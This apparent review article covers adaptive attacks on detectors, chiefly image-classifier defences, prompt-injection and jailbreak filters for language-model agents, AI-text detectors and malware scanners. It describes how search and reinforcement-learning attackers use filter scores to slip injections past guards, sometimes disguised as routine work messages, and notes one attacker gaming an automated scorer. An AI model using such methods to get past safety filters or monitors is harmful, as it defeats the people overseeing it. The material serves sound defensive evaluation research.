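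The detector in the last row held up best. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a combined function like G, and it still caught 60% of their images. They traced the failure to their loss, whose parts differed too much in size. So they sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network, averaged the basic loss over them, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector mostly withstood an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to change the image about five times as much to evade this detector, though people still couldn't see the change.

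Most of the original evaluations had relied on weak attacks, and several used only MNIST. The detector in the third row caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, but far fewer from a stronger attack, even though neither kind was designed to evade it. Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered digits that came from the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black until an attack alters them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST an attacker could avoid creating it by leaving the border unchanged.

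### Defences that only hid the gradient

By 2018 many researchers were testing their defences against repeated gradient attacks, and some defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that had appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Most were meant to classify altered images correctly, a task closely related to detecting them. Seven had what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which means the defence made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is roughly like a staircase, which climbs even though each step is flat, so someone who judges only by the slope underfoot won't find the way up.

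Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is lost. The developers had combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. They reported that the model still labelled 80% of the attacked images correctly.

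Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding when computing the model's answer, but put a smooth approximation in its place when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The same trick works on many defences that clean an image before classifying it. If the cleaning step g barely changes the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat it as doing nothing:

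∇f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at g(x̂)

Other defences added randomness, which changes the gradient's direction each time it is computed. Attackers can counter this by averaging the gradient over many random draws at every step. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader attack as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran the broader attack and reduced accuracy to 0%. Another team had tested its randomised network with a single gradient step from a single random draw. Averaging ten draws per step also reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

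One detector recognised adversarial images by their distance from neighbouring images. Its developers tested it with an attack that tried to both fool the classifier and lower the detector's score, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made images that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The developers' attack had failed because gradient search couldn't minimise its loss, even though that loss took the detector into account.

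Six of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients failed completely and one failed partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training and were as robust as claimed. Even the better of these two classified only 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by about 8/255.

### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

Researchers responded to these failures by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The same team chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to cover different ideas, and weakened every one. The developers of twelve confirmed the results, and the developers of the other didn't reply.

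The table shows seven of the thirteen, all tested on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by about 8/255 of its range, or by 0.01 for Ensemble Diversity.

| Defence | Problem with the original test | Accuracy under original attack | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Few steps, and no attack that queried the model for scores or decisions | 50.0% | 0.16% |
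| Ensemble Diversity | Only ten steps for the main attacks | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient | 57% | under 5% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | No adaptive attack | 24% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net, standard training | Attack did not average over the defence's random choices | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference | Averaged finished attacks instead of averaging the gradient at each step | about 57% | 43.9% |
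| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, as a detector | Loss spent effort on scores that didn't affect the verdict | 30% | 11% |

Few of these breaks needed a new idea. For Ensemble Diversity, which combines several networks trained to disagree, tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking 50 steps instead of ten cut it to 20%, and taking 250 cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points lowered it to 7%. A different published attack, run repeatedly on the images still classified correctly, then reduced accuracy to zero. The developers had tested the defense against many attacks, but several were nearly the same, so when one failed the others were likely to fail too.

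The Odds are Odd shows how an attack can be adaptive and still have the wrong goal. Its detector adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores shift. It catches images that sit too close to the boundary between two labels, because noise can push them across it, and images that the classifier labels with unnatural confidence. Standard attacks produce one kind or the other. The developers reported a 71.4% detection rate. They had averaged an attack over the noise, but it still aimed for as much confidence as possible.

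Tramèr and colleagues chose an innocent image xₜ with a different label and made the altered image copy its raw scores:

minimise ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²

An image that gets the same scores as an ordinary picture is neither too close to the decision boundary nor classified with too much confidence. Such images cut the detection rate to 17%, and to 0% when the attack also averaged over the noise. Against that second attack, the detector flagged natural images more often than adversarial ones.

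Three of the thirteen papers contained no adaptive attack, and the test code in others appeared to contain mistakes. One team wrote its own version of projected gradient descent but left out the "sign" step, which made the attack much weaker. The team also tried to minimise four quantities at once. Tramèr and colleagues replaced this attack with a simple search along the line between the original image and a confidently misclassified one, and the detector caught none of the resulting images. They recommend keeping attacks as simple as possible, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack failed.

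### Signs of a weak evaluation

Several of these mistakes were visible in the published numbers. If one attacker can do everything another can and more, the better-equipped attacker's best result must be at least as good. When a test finds the opposite, it hasn't found the best attack, and its figure overstates the defence's security. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues derive a set of warning signs from this reasoning:

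- A larger budget, such as a larger permitted change, doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails to reach 100%.
- An attacker without access to the internals does better than one with access.
- One gradient step works better than many, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient search missed.

Thermometer Encoding showed the third sign, reporting 80% accuracy against its own white-box attack but only 67% against images transferred from another model. Error Correcting Codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half its range. Such an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier choosing among ten labels can be right more than about 10% of the time. The paper took the fall in accuracy as "crucial evidence" of real robustness, although accuracy should have fallen much further.

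Tramèr and colleagues add that an adaptive attack should clearly beat one that ignores the defence. For one version of Mixup Inference, the two attacks gave nearly the same result, which suggested that the adaptive one wasn't well adapted to the defence.

These checks can reveal a bad test, but passing them doesn't prove that a test is good. The published results for The Odds are Odd contained no obvious warning sign. Some of the checks also don't apply to other kinds of detectors. An attacker with no limits can always beat an image classifier by swapping in a picture of something else, but someone who gets past a chat filter by swapping a harmful request for a harmless one won't get the harmful answer. Comparing larger and smaller budgets is still useful for chat filters. If an attack does no better with 10,000 queries than with 100, the test may have used a poor search.

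### When the defence relies on a secret

Companies rarely publish their filters' weights, so some would call a white-box test unfair. Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets, as long as they resemble a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker can't learn it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

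By this standard, a commercial filter's weights are a poor secret because replacing them requires retraining the filter. Its threshold is easy to replace, but an attacker who sees scores and verdicts together can soon infer it.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much hiding a model's parameters hinders an attacker. They split the MNIST training data in half, trained one model on each half, and gave the attacker only one model. Against an ordinary classifier, 98% of the attacker's images also fooled the hidden model, with an average change of 5.1. Against classifiers retrained with an "adversarial" label, 98% again succeeded, with an average change of 5.3. With full access, the attacker had needed changes of only 2.05 and 2.26, respectively. Secrecy therefore helped considerably and probably made the changes visible, since the researchers say people begin to notice them at about 3.8. But secrecy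 helped the undefended classifier just as much, and the detector increased the change the attacker needed by only 4%.

A developer who relies on a secret can report results both for attackers who know it and for those who don't. If a filter stops 95% of attacks while its weights are hidden but 5% once they leak, its security depends on how long they stay hidden. Testing against attackers who don't know the secret also requires good attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that researchers have focused on white-box attackers and largely neglected adaptive attacks by people who can only send queries.

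Some defenders go further and assume that the attacker doesn't know the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner tested that case only to show that some detectors failed even then. According to Carlini and colleagues, the two now regret not saying so and ask others not to cite their paper to justify such tests.

### Can a defender ever have done enough?

A developer might object that "adaptive" has no fixed end point, because however many attacks a detector survives, a critic can say that a cleverer one would have worked. Tramèr and colleagues concede much of this in an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem": for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it and is still insecure, so no fixed list of attacks can show that a defence is secure. They also insist that no automated tool can evaluate a defence comprehensively, though they wrote this before language models could read a defence's code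 and write an attack on it.

The threat model answers part of the objection. If a developer claims that a classifier keeps 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031, others can test that claim, but only attacks within that limit can refute it. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to this rule. Someone who succeeds with a larger change may still have learned something useful.

Testers can also give reasons for stopping. Tramèr and colleagues explained why they stopped attacking Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a defence they had expected to be robust and whose accuracy they never reduced to zero. Both the defence and their attacks were simple, which left little room for hidden errors. Doubling the number of attack steps to 200 and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They concluded that a much stronger attack was unlikely, but acknowledged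 that their experiments did not prove this.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to test whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. They alter the defended network slightly so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the attack on the altered network. If the attack can't find an example known to exist, its failure against the real defence is weak evidence of robustness. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke the same defences passed it. Passing doesn't guarantee that an attack would find every other weakness, but critics can ask for this specific test instead of just asking for a stronger attack.

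Some defences survive adaptive attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) retested defences against adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns that an attacker places in a scene to confuse software that locates objects. Its adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, but left another, PAD, largely unaffected. Among defences against small changes to an image, adversarial training has lasted best. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

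## What adaptive testing found about language-model filters

Researchers had spent years learning to test image classifiers against adaptive attacks before language-model filters came into use, but few applied the practice to these filters. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers of language-model defences usually test them on published lists of jailbreaks and prompt injections, or briefly run a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defence. They consider this worse than the state of image-classifier testing ten years earlier. To show what such tests miss, they attacked twelve published defences and got past all of them, in most cases with a success rate above 90%, where the developers had mostly reported rates near zero.

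Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had already helped break many of the image-classifier defences.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Six of the twelve defences are detectors. Four are filters that screen text for prompt injections: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction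 for that action probably came from the data the agent was reading, so MELON flags that data.

Of the six defences that aren't detectors, Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt, while Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues allow for attackers at all three access levels: white-box, score-based and decision-only. They used four kinds of attacker:

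- A gradient attacker uses the model's gradient to choose which tokens to change.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that score well.
- A search attacker has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts so far.
- Human attackers compete for prizes.

All four repeat the same loop of proposing inputs, scoring them and using the best to propose more. For each defence, the researchers ran only the attacks they thought most likely to succeed. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how efficiently.

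The defences that aren't detectors did badly. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. An operator who puts a filter in front of a model with one of these defences can't rely on the model to resist whatever the filter misses.

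Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because attackers can exploit automated scoring too. Against StruQ, for example, their reinforcement-learning attacker learned to earn a high score by repeating one string many times, which did not measure the defence's security.

### What happened to the filters

The researchers tested the four filters and MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with tools such as email while an attacker plants text in the data the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction, for example by sending an email the user never asked for. The search attacker could submit up to 800 queries per scenario. After each query to a filter, it saw the filter's verdict and confidence score.

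The table compares this attacker with a static attack, which uses a single template that comes with the benchmark. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks the agent completed.

| Detector | Static attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack success, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
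| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Without a filter, the search attacker always succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. PromptGuard lowered the attacker's success rate by only six percentage points, while PIGuard, the most resistant filter, lowered it by 29. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success rose from 13 without a filter to between 21 and 46 with one.

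GPT-5 Mini resisted the static template every time, with or without a filter. A developer who used that template to test any of these filters in front of GPT-5 Mini would have measured an attack success rate of 0% and learned nothing about the filter. Protect AI's 81% with that model comes from a slightly different set of tasks, because the researchers left out those that the filter made impossible by removing the data the attacker wanted. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker.

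PIGuard's resistance came with a large drop in the agent's usefulness. The agent completed 39% of user tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it, presumably because the filter removed harmless data that the agent needed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their small advantage at a threshold with an acceptable false positive rate. They also say that all the filters substantially reduced the agent's usefulness, but their figures for PromptGuard show almost no loss. PromptGuard also stopped the fewest attacks, so it may seldom flag anything.

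Many of the texts that got through looked like routine work messages. They were not obviously harmful and didn't openly tell the agent to disregard its user. Nasr and colleagues point out that a filter that sees such a text out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of innocent mail. Better training data may not solve this, since the same sentence can be a legitimate instruction or an attack, depending on who wrote it.

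The search attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a deployed filter seldom reveals. Anyone can download PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector and compute the scores, so a real attacker could have the same access. That access is less realistic for Model Armor, which is proprietary. But the people in the prize contest had no scores and didn't know whether a defence was in place, and they still produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors.

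Keeping the design secret also gave limited protection. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the search attacker succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without being told that MELON existed, and 95% of the time once the researchers gave it the MELON paper and code. Data Sentinel failed in every case, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would have.

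Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Their results for the four filters don't follow this pattern, since PIGuard did best against both the static template and the search attacker. Static results may therefore help to rank filters, but they are a poor guide to how well any filter will resist an adaptive attacker. MELON also had a static rate of 0%, but the search attacker beat it 89% of the time.

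The researchers also warn against comparing success rates across all twelve defences, since they tested each one on the benchmark its developers had used or a similar one. Comparisons within the table are fairer because the benchmark and the attacker were the same.

Their choice of defences also limits what can be concluded from a score of twelve out of twelve. They left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted data, because in most of their scenarios an attack on such a system would always fail. They also did not test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They still recommend filters as one layer of a defence, because filters are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

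A separate team had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences and bypassed them all, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

### People against programs

People were better than programs at attacking language models, at least in 2025, whereas a program that follows the gradient finds adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people entered. Entrants typed text into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded.

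The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. In every scenario, at least one contest participant succeeded.

This comparison favours the people because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario, while the search ran only once and its results vary a lot from run to run. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of beating a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Three people individually attempted all 29 scenarios. The search did better than two of them and slightly worse than the third, who succeeded in 75%.

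In the contest, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with PromptGuard in place, compared with 9.3% without it. The scoring rules are a more likely explanation than the filter, which only blocks text and so is unlikely to have made attacks easier. Participants earned more points for shorter texts, so someone who had found a text that worked had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it. The share of successful submissions therefore depends heavily on who took part and what they did after their first success. It is less informative than whether anybody succeeded and after how many tries.

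The gap between human and automated attackers may have narrowed since then. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the search attacker's candidates, and a stronger model would probably write better ones. The researchers also expected that running the search several times in parallel would raise its success rate.

### When filters catch most jailbreaks

Two months after *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared, Xin and colleagues reported much more favourable results for filters. They ran jailbreaks from ten published attack methods through several filters, checking both the prompt and the answer. For nearly every method, at least one filter could detect the attacks, and they concluded that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

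LlamaGuard caught between 72% and 99% of the attacks from nine methods aimed at the model Llama-3.1-8B, while OpenAI's moderation filter caught between 24% and 86%. GradSafe, which examines a model's gradients, missed every attack from two of the methods.

One of the ten methods, Adaptive Attacks, succeeded against the model Mistral-7B 99% of the time without a filter. LlamaGuard and OpenAI's filter each flagged every one of its prompts. But this was a static test of the filters, because the method's inventors had adapted it to the refusals of language models and had no reason to make its prompts look harmless to a separate classifier.

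Both studies can therefore be right. Xin and colleagues measured how often filters catch existing jailbreaks written to beat a model. Nasr and colleagues measured how often an attacker succeeds within 800 tries, guided by the filter's responses.

The studies also differ in ways unrelated to adaptation. One tested jailbreaks, and the other tested its filters mostly on prompt injections. They also tested different versions of PromptGuard. Xin and colleagues counted every attack prompt a filter flagged, even those that would have failed anyway. Without filters, the nine methods succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B between 5% and 56% of the time, so a large share of the flagged prompts were harmless in practice.

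Still, their study contains evidence that filters make an attacker's job harder. They found that some of the more advanced attacks evaded detection but were less effective overall. The results for GPT-5 Mini are consistent with this: adding PIGuard cut the search attacker's success from 75% to 49%. With a filter in place, the attacker has to find an input that fools both the filter and the model, which is harder than fooling either alone.

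Even a detection rate for a known attack can vary a lot between tests. In the PAIR attack, one language model rewrites requests to get past another. Xin and colleagues found that LlamaGuard's input check flagged between 67% and 87% of PAIR prompts, depending on the model under attack. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, found that a later version, Llama Guard 4, flagged only 30%. Their own detector, LADE, flagged 78% of PAIR prompts and every prompt from three other attacks. PAIR writes new prompts for each model, so two teams reporting results "against PAIR" may have used quite different inputs.

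### Detectors whose developers attacked them

Most filters learn from examples of attacks, which may be why new attacks get past them. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training detectors only on harmless text and flagging whatever looks unusual. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built two such detectors, which use a language model's activations. With Llama-3-8B, one of them had an AUROC of 0.937 but caught only 46% of unsafe items at a 5% false positive rate. With Gemma 4 26B, its AUROC was 0.856 and it caught 26% at the same false positive rate. An operator who needed a false positive rate of 1% or less would catch no more than these percentages, and probably less.

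Such a detector can also mistake new harmless text for an attack. With its threshold set to give 5% false positives on familiar text, it flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless text from two sources missing from its training data, depending on the language model. Chen and colleagues reduced this to at most 4.1% by adjusting the scores with a small labelled sample. But the sample included unsafe examples, so the corrected detector again depends partly on prior knowledge of attacks.

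Attackers can also adapt to a detector that is trained on harmless text and flags unusual inputs. To evade it, they have to make a harmful input look ordinary, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the image detector The Odds are Odd.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector can make this kind of imitation harder by monitoring more of the model. Their detector, MTK, follows a prompt through the model's layers and records which known harmless prompts it most resembles at each layer. Harmless prompts tend to stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and drift towards harmless ones. MTK flags prompts that drift in this way.

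The researchers first showed that older detectors fail easily. The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, and searched for prompts that would produce a harmful answer and avoid detection. One older detector, HiddenDetect, checks how closely a prompt's activations resemble those that lead to a refusal. With HiddenDetect's threshold set for 5% false positives, the attack produced harmful answers from Vicuna-7B 90% of the time, and the detector caught almost none of these prompts. On the same model, MTK caught 85% of the prompts from an adaptive attack.

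That is a large improvement, but the test method calls for caution. Zhang and colleagues generated their adaptive attacks with GCG, a gradient method. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend other kinds of attack. A search attacker or a group of people might do better against MTK.

The second concern is how they combine the attack's two aims into one number:

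evasion success = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

Multiplying the share of attacks that work by the share the detector misses gives the share that do both only if the detector is equally likely to catch working and failed attacks. Suppose half of all attacks produce a harmful answer and the detector catches 85% of all attacks. Multiplying 50% by 15% gives 7.5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero, if every missed attack failed, to 15%, if every missed attack worked. A tester can avoid this problem by counting the attacks that both work and escape detection.

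Developers also use the word "adaptive" for different kinds of attacker. Zhang and colleagues mean one who knows the detector and optimises against it. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who may refine a request over a limited number of rounds, based on the target model's earlier responses. Its abstract claims strong robustness under tests that include adaptive attacks. Before comparing this claim with the one for MTK, a reader needs to know what the attacker could see and whether the attack responded to the detector or only to the chatbot behind it.

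A developer can also retrain a detector on the attacks that beat it and then test it again. Kanwat (2026) did this in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* with Shieldstral, a small open guard model, after finding that added text could mislead it about which passage to judge. Before retraining, attacks of this type succeeded on 75% of the harmful requests the guard normally flagged. Afterwards they succeeded on 0.8% to 1.6%, even though the test used variants Kanwat had kept out of the training data.

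Kanwat then ran a search that had access to the retrained guard's scores, and it got past the guard on 47 of 50 requests. Without this test, the weakness would have looked almost completely fixed. The variants held out of training had all shared a feature that the search could change. On 26 of the 47 requests, the search also succeeded with added text that didn't use the original trick, so the guard had other weaknesses that the retraining hadn't addressed.

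These experiments measured only whether attacks got past the guard. A model behind it might still refuse some of the requests, so 47 of 50 is probably higher than the success rate against a complete system. The contrast between the two tests still holds, because both measured success at the guard. It also shows why testing on attacks held back from training isn't enough, since those attacks only test whether a detector generalises to variants its developer thought of, and an attacker may find others.

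### Success over several rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides a standard benchmark for attackers who work in rounds. In its 21 scenarios, language models attack other language models. The attacking model has up to 15 rounds and can change its approach after seeing the defender's earlier responses, while the defending model treats each message as a new conversation. The defenders are models with their own safeguards rather than separate filters, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors.

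When Jain and colleagues counted only the first round, attacks succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time. Over 15 rounds, the rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0%, depending on the defender. A test with one message per scenario would have made these models look almost perfectly secure.

Adaptation may not explain all of the increase, because 15 rounds also give the attacker 15 tries. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who never adapted would still succeed at least once 14% of the time. The distinction matters little to an operator, since a real attacker can both repeat and adapt.

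AI systems can now devise such attacks without a person writing or choosing the individual attempts. Different systems find different weaknesses. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. A developer who tests with only one automated attacker, even a strong one, may therefore miss more than half of the attacks that several would find together.

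The defenders also had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against both GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model. These rates come from few trials, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for each of the others), though the Opus interval doesn't overlap the other two. Across all the scenarios, the rankings of the three defenders agreed only weakly, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. An operator choosing between these models would learn more from results in the scenarios closest to the planned use than from the overall rate.

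## Whether the same gap appears in scanners for text, malware and model files

Someone attacking a chat filter can send almost any text that gets the answer they want, but many other attackers have less freedom. A student disguising a machine-written essay must preserve its meaning, and a malware author altering a program must keep it running. These constraints might protect a detector by ruling out most of the changes an attacker could otherwise try.

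| What the detector checks | What the attacker must preserve | What the attacker can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text | Meaning and readability | Verdicts, and often scores, from public websites or downloadable detectors |
| Programs (malware) | A program that still runs and does the same harm | Verdicts from their own copy of an antivirus product |
| Model files and agent add-ons | A file that still loads, or instructions an agent still follows, with the harm intact | The rules and verdicts of open-source scanners |
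| Models with hidden backdoors | The hidden behaviour, and normal behaviour the rest of the time | The model's weights, and the scanner's method if its maker has published it |

### AI-written text

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained a language model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and tested it against five detectors. One detector checks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's operator creates by making the model slightly favour certain words. They set every detector to a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the detection rates for text from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model.

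| Detector | Original text | About a fifth of the words changed | Heaviest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 15.8% | 28.5% |

Most of the heavily paraphrased passages kept their meaning. On an automatic measure of similarity, 94% scored above the average for pairs of human paraphrases.

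Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each passage once, without feedback from the detectors. An attacker who can see the verdict and try again should do better. The operator of a watermark can prevent this by keeping the detector private, but a company that sells its detector to universities can't easily do that.

Krishna and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which the model's operator stores everything the model writes and searches that record for passages with the same meaning as the text being checked. It caught between 80% and 97% of the paraphrases at a 1% false positive rate. But *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a later survey, describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of such a search by 75%. The survey adds that nobody had established whether the text kept its meaning after five rounds, as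 the attacker would need it to.

Current detectors rarely flag writing known to be human. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged none of 10,000 web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Detectors do much worse on text from a humanizer, a program that rewrites machine text to pass as human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of AI-labelled rewrites that had gone through a commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI. The company promises a refund if a detector flags its output, so it has a strong reason to keep testing against popular detectors, and students who pay for the service benefit without doing any testing themselves.

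The same study found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and cites this as evidence against the low false positive rates that detector companies advertise. That conclusion is doubtful because some of the researchers may have used AI to write their abstracts. The 2019 web pages give a cleaner estimate of the false positive rate.

Rewriting without feedback can also make text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small language model to rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections. A light rewrite never made the text harder to detect and often made it easier, apparently because the small model added patterns of its own. A second, heavier rewrite reduced one detector's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

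### Malware classifiers

An attacker can slightly change any pixel of an image and still have an image, but one wrong byte in an instruction can make a program crash. Malware authors therefore keep to changes that preserve the program's behaviour, and a fair test has to include running the altered file to check that it still works.

Attackers were already getting malware past scanners in 2019. A public contest that year gave entrants full access to three classifiers and challenged them to get 50 malicious Windows programs past them. The organisers ran the programs to check that they still behaved as before, and the winner got all 50 past all three classifiers. In July, the security company Skylight Cyber announced that one simple method got most of the malware it tried past a machine-learning antivirus product sold by Cylance.

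Newer classifiers seem harder to beat with ready-made tools. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested several programs that alter malware automatically. These easily evaded EMBER, a 2018 classifier that researchers still use as a standard target, but none could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. The leading antivirus products also resisted the attacks better than the others. The test covered only existing attack programs, though, and someone who studied a single product might do better. The experimenters also relied on the attack programs' design to keep the malware working and didn't run the altered files, so some of the evasions they counted may involve malware that no longer works.

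*PhantomCall* (2026) shows how to count only the useful evasions. It measures the attack success rate and then the share of successful evasions that keep the original behaviour:

useful evasion rate = attack success rate × share of successful evasions that still work

If 80% of altered files evade the classifier and half of the files that evade it still work, the useful rate is 40%. *PhantomCall* also reports how quickly an attack produces such files, since an attack that takes hours per file is less of a threat than one that takes minutes. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) instead measures effort by the average number of queries an attack needs.

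*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) gives an overall success rate of 24.9% for attacks that had to keep a Windows program intact. That figure matches the 29.3% attack success rate multiplied twice by 92.4%, the share of files that passed structural checks. The correct calculation multiplies by that share only once, which gives 27%. Even that is only an estimate of how often an attack evades detection and leaves a working program, because a file with a valid structure may still fail to run.

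### Model files and agent add-ons

People often share trained models as pickle files, a Python format that can carry malicious code. Hugging Face, the most widely used platform for sharing models, scans uploads for such code. Most model-file scanners check the functions a file calls against a list of dangerous ones.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compared such scanners with the paper's own, ModelShield. ModelShield opens and runs the model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. The table shows four of the tools. The last column covers 29 methods that other researchers had already published for disguising an attack.

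| Scanner | Known malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Disguised attacks caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 14 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 19 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 29 |

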